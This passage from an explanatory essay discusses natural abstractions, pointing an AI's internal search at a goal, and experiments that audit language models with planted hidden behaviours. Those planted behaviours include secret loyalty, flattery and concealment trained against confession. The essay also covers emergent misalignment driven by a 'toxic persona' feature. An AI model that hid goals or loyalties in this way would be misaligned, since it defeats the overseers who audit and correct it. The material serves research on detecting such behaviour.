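Redundancy is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose two cameras always record correctly whether someone is smiling, and the person's mood matches their smile 90% of the time. If the recordings have nothing else in common, the smile is an exact natural latent over them, but happiness is not, because each recording leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Any AI whose latent explains the recordings must therefore have the concept of the smile. For happiness, the theorem guarantees only that the AI's latent leaves at most 0.94 bits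 of uncertainty, and total ignorance would be one bit. A reader of the paper pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

More observations would help, but only with prediction. Two sets of 25 independent signs of happiness, each right 90% of the time, have the same structure as the two 25-cell blocks, so happiness would be an almost perfect natural latent over them. But an AI that could produce all the signs directly would not need to make anyone happy, just as overwriting a block of cells does not change the hidden bit.

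People can care about things they have no way to observe, such as whether a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily. The friend's happiness and the happiness of ghosts both fail the redundancy condition, so the theorem treats them alike, although there is a fact about the friend and none about the ghosts. Telling the two cases apart is a large part of the pointers problem.

Even when every condition holds, developers would still have to find the function that turns the AI's latent into the person's.

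### Are "human values" redundant anywhere?

A person's aversion to pain shows up in almost any large sample of their choices, so it is redundant across samples. But choices also reflect the person's mistaken beliefs, and they don't reveal the person's values about outcomes the choices couldn't affect.

We could also look for human values in a whole population. We could learn the values that nearly everyone shares from any two large groups of people, but not those specific to one culture or person. Condensation would put these values in different latents, some covering everyone, some covering particular groups and some covering individual people. "Human values" would then be many latents, and a developer would still have to decide which ones to include and how to weigh them.

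Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that if most AI systems learned human values as a natural concept, even very simple alignment schemes might work. If AI systems learn only simpler component concepts, such as "person" and "pain", they should still be easier to interpret, but someone has to build the goal from those concepts.

Few people have applied the theory in detail to concepts of this kind. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins, and very rarely discussing "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness". In the comments, one reader proposed "honesty" as a test. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home as food, but we wouldn't normally call the person who set it dishonest, probably because people don't communicate with ants. If honesty applies only between agents of similar ability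 who deal with each other, a superintelligent AI might not apply it to people.

Another reader replied that an ambush in war is deceptive, but luring enemies with a white flag is much worse, because both sides need to be able to trust signals of surrender. A third thought that calling behaviour "dishonest" already means judging it to be bad. This is a difficulty for any theory in which concepts are found in the world, since two observers could know all the same facts about a deception and still judge it differently.

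*The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the related worry that an AI may have only very fuzzy concepts of the things people care about. A fuzzy concept can be good enough for predicting what people will write and still leave unusual cases undecided. An AI that optimizes hard is likely to reach those cases.

### Redirecting an internal search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes to install a goal in a trained AI directly. He assumes that the AI has natural concepts, and that it contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. With good enough interpretability tools, researchers would then:

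1. find the AI's concept for the intended target, or write the target in terms of the AI's concepts;
2. find the search process;
3. set the search's input to that target.

This would avoid a standard alignment problem, that training an AI for one goal may produce one that pursues another. Researchers would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values". He expects they would need to repeat the procedure throughout training, starting while the search is only partly formed. He doesn't consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

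Readers mostly questioned whether a trained AI would contain such a search. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it relies on shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless. An AI whose skill came mainly from such shortcuts would become much less capable if researchers changed its goal.

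Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a point, ignoring the walls, is a useful guide wherever one wants to go. People also seem to have a search process that can be used for new goals. The same person can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and write the moderation policy for a website.

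One critic asked what would happen to the part of the AI that sets goals for the search. Wentworth replied that researchers would replace only the outermost goal, and the search could still set its own subgoals. The critic found this design plausible for a trained system, but still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training, with search in a minor role.

### Would "goal" and "search" count as concepts?

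A thermostat's set-point is about the simplest thing anyone would call a goal. You can infer it from any day's record of the indoor temperature, and records from different days share little else apart from the effects of the weather. The set-point is therefore a good natural latent over days, and it would be near the top of a condensation of the records. It also qualifies on the causal account, since changing it changes the temperature on every later day. Lighting a stove changes the temperature but not the set-point, so an experiment can distinguish the goal from its usual effects.

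Renormalization suggests a reason why goals would matter at large scales. Suppose each action moves a system towards its goal by a tenth of the random spread in the action's effects, and the random parts are independent. Adding the actions in pairs doubles this drift towards the goal but multiplies the spread by only √2. The ratio of drift to spread therefore grows by a factor of √2 at each step, which makes a steady goal a relevant direction in the technical sense. After 100 actions the drift equals the spread, and after 10,000 it is ten times as large.

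An AI's goal is redundant across samples of its conversations only if it consistently affects what the AI says. An AI that is secretly loyal to one country may act on that loyalty only in rare situations, so most samples would reveal nothing about it. An intervention could still expose the loyalty, but only if the experimenter tested those situations.

"Search" is harder to classify because it is a kind of mechanism. A large enough table of stored answers can produce the same behaviour as a search, so behaviour alone can't distinguish the two. Causal abstraction can distinguish them by changing intermediate steps inside the system, but only if researchers restrict the alignment map. Chan, Lang and Jenner also think many such concepts, including "agency" and "modularity", are more like mathematical concepts than physical ones such as "tree", and the theory of natural abstractions doesn't directly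 cover mathematical concepts.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

To test methods for reading goals, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and most versions rarely admit to theirs. An AI investigator examined each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

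The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used a second AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

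The audits came closest to testing redundancy, because the investigator had to recover a behaviour from a limited sample of conversations. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary replies, and the investigator found them reliably by chatting. It identified a model's attitude to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users, which shows more clearly over several turns, in only 17. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test mediation, which would require the planted behaviour to explain everything that separate conversations have in common.

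The success of an audit also depends on how researchers made the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between the success of audits by chat and how readily a model put its bias into words. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on the training method. A goal that nobody planted may therefore not be as easy to find.

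### Traits that govern broad misbehaviour

A language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 of a sparse autoencoder's 2.1 million features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each one.

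The feature with the strongest effect, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

This experiment used the causal criterion, because steering is an intervention. It also used something close to redundancy, since bad advice on health, law or car maintenance activated the same feature, and the responses to a single prompt were enough to identify the misaligned models. But the feature is probably not a mediator, because different training data led to different kinds of misbehaviour and no single feature matched any model's pattern. For example, steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

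The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad and behavioural tests still found no misbehaviour. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misbehaviour. The concept therefore seems to have stayed in place while its influence on the model rose and fell. Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

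In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a similar trait before any bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, the same response twice, describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious. Only the description changed, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences gave similar sets of directions across four unrelated topics, with an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

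Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misbehaviour from 27.7% of responses to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model raised misbehaviour to as much as 45.4%. The trait therefore passed a test of redundancy across subjects and an intervention test in both directions. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning from that data in general.

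Nadaf also tried to remove the trait after training by editing the model's weights, and failed in three different ways. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure re-formed inside the space the edit had cleared. The trait's stability helps with detecting it but makes it hard to remove. All these measurements come from one model.

There is also some evidence of agreement across models. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), fine-tuning changed only 7–27% of features, and in every model tested the misaligned versions had stronger features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity became weaker. But the models agree only on broad categories, which is a weaker result than a match between individual features.

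Having a trait also doesn't amount to having a goal. A reckless persona changes how a model responds in many situations, but an AI with a goal would choose different means in different situations to reach the same end. None of these experiments tested whether a model did this, and none replaced the input of an internal search, which Wentworth's proposal requires.

### Doubts about the theory's use

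Nate Soares, who had worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Wentworth's research in 2023. He shared the hope behind it. Once someone knows the energy of a gas in a box, being smarter barely improves their long-range predictions unless they can simulate every molecule, so even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy. Soares wanted to know whether anything similar holds for windows and trees, and thought Wentworth's mathematics didn't show that it does.

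One objection was that the theorem he examined required infinitely many variables, but there are only finitely many windows. Another was that a second result assumed that a small summary of the evidence exists, which was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. Natural latents have since dealt with the first objection but not the second, because nothing in their definition requires them to be small.

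Soares also guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which ones it used. If so, developers might write a goal in terms of a natural abstraction that the AI had never formed.

Chan, Lang and Jenner found it plausible that a theory of abstraction would help define values, because people value high-level things such as music and apples. They were less sure that the theory has to come first, since people can do a lot of useful probability without the measure theory that underlies it. They also thought that ordinary interpretability research was already showing which concepts AI systems learn, while Wentworth's programme had produced no major experiments in over three years. One of them later wrote that they still stood by the criticisms.

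Wentworth replied that interpretability needs a theory of what to look for. Researchers have understood small circuits, such as edge detectors, by following how they transform their inputs. But a whole network is also a circuit with known inputs, so if this method were enough, interpretability would already be solved.

When a reader asked about applications, an author of the natural latents paper answered that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models is probably very confused. The plan is to complete the core theory of agency first. The theory's proponents therefore didn't ask for the experiments on personas and hidden behaviours as tests, and the successes of those experiments give the theory little support. But the theory has no tests of its own, so developers can't yet use it to tell which concepts are safe to put in a goal.

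### Evidence that a goal concept stays fixed under pressure

To test whether a concept stays accurate under optimization, researchers would need a goal they can measure independently, such as the health of patients in a simulated clinic. They would first locate the AI's concept of patient health and choose a simple rule for reading it from the activations. They would then search for plans that score highly on this reading and compare the scores with the patients' actual health.

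The pressure should increase in measured steps. Choosing the best of *n* random plans shifts the distribution of plans by

log₂ *n* − (*n* − 1)/(*n* ln 2)

bits, which is about 2.0 bits for the best of ten and 8.6 bits for the best of 1,024. If the patients' health keeps improving as the reading rises, the concept has held up at that level of pressure. If the reading rises while their health stays the same or gets worse, the search has found a gap between the reading and the developers' concept.

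A stricter test would train the AI itself to score highly on the reading. Researchers would then measure how many bits of uncertainty about the old concept remain once they know the new one. They would also set the concept to different values in unfamiliar situations and check whether the AI changes its plans to match. They should repeat the test on models that acquired the goal through different training methods, because audit results depend heavily on the method.

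Success at one level of pressure wouldn't guarantee success at a higher one, since a search of 1,000 plans will usually miss a one-in-a-million exception. The evidence would be most convincing if researchers used a concept's measured errors to predict how much pressure it can withstand, and then found that it failed at about that level.
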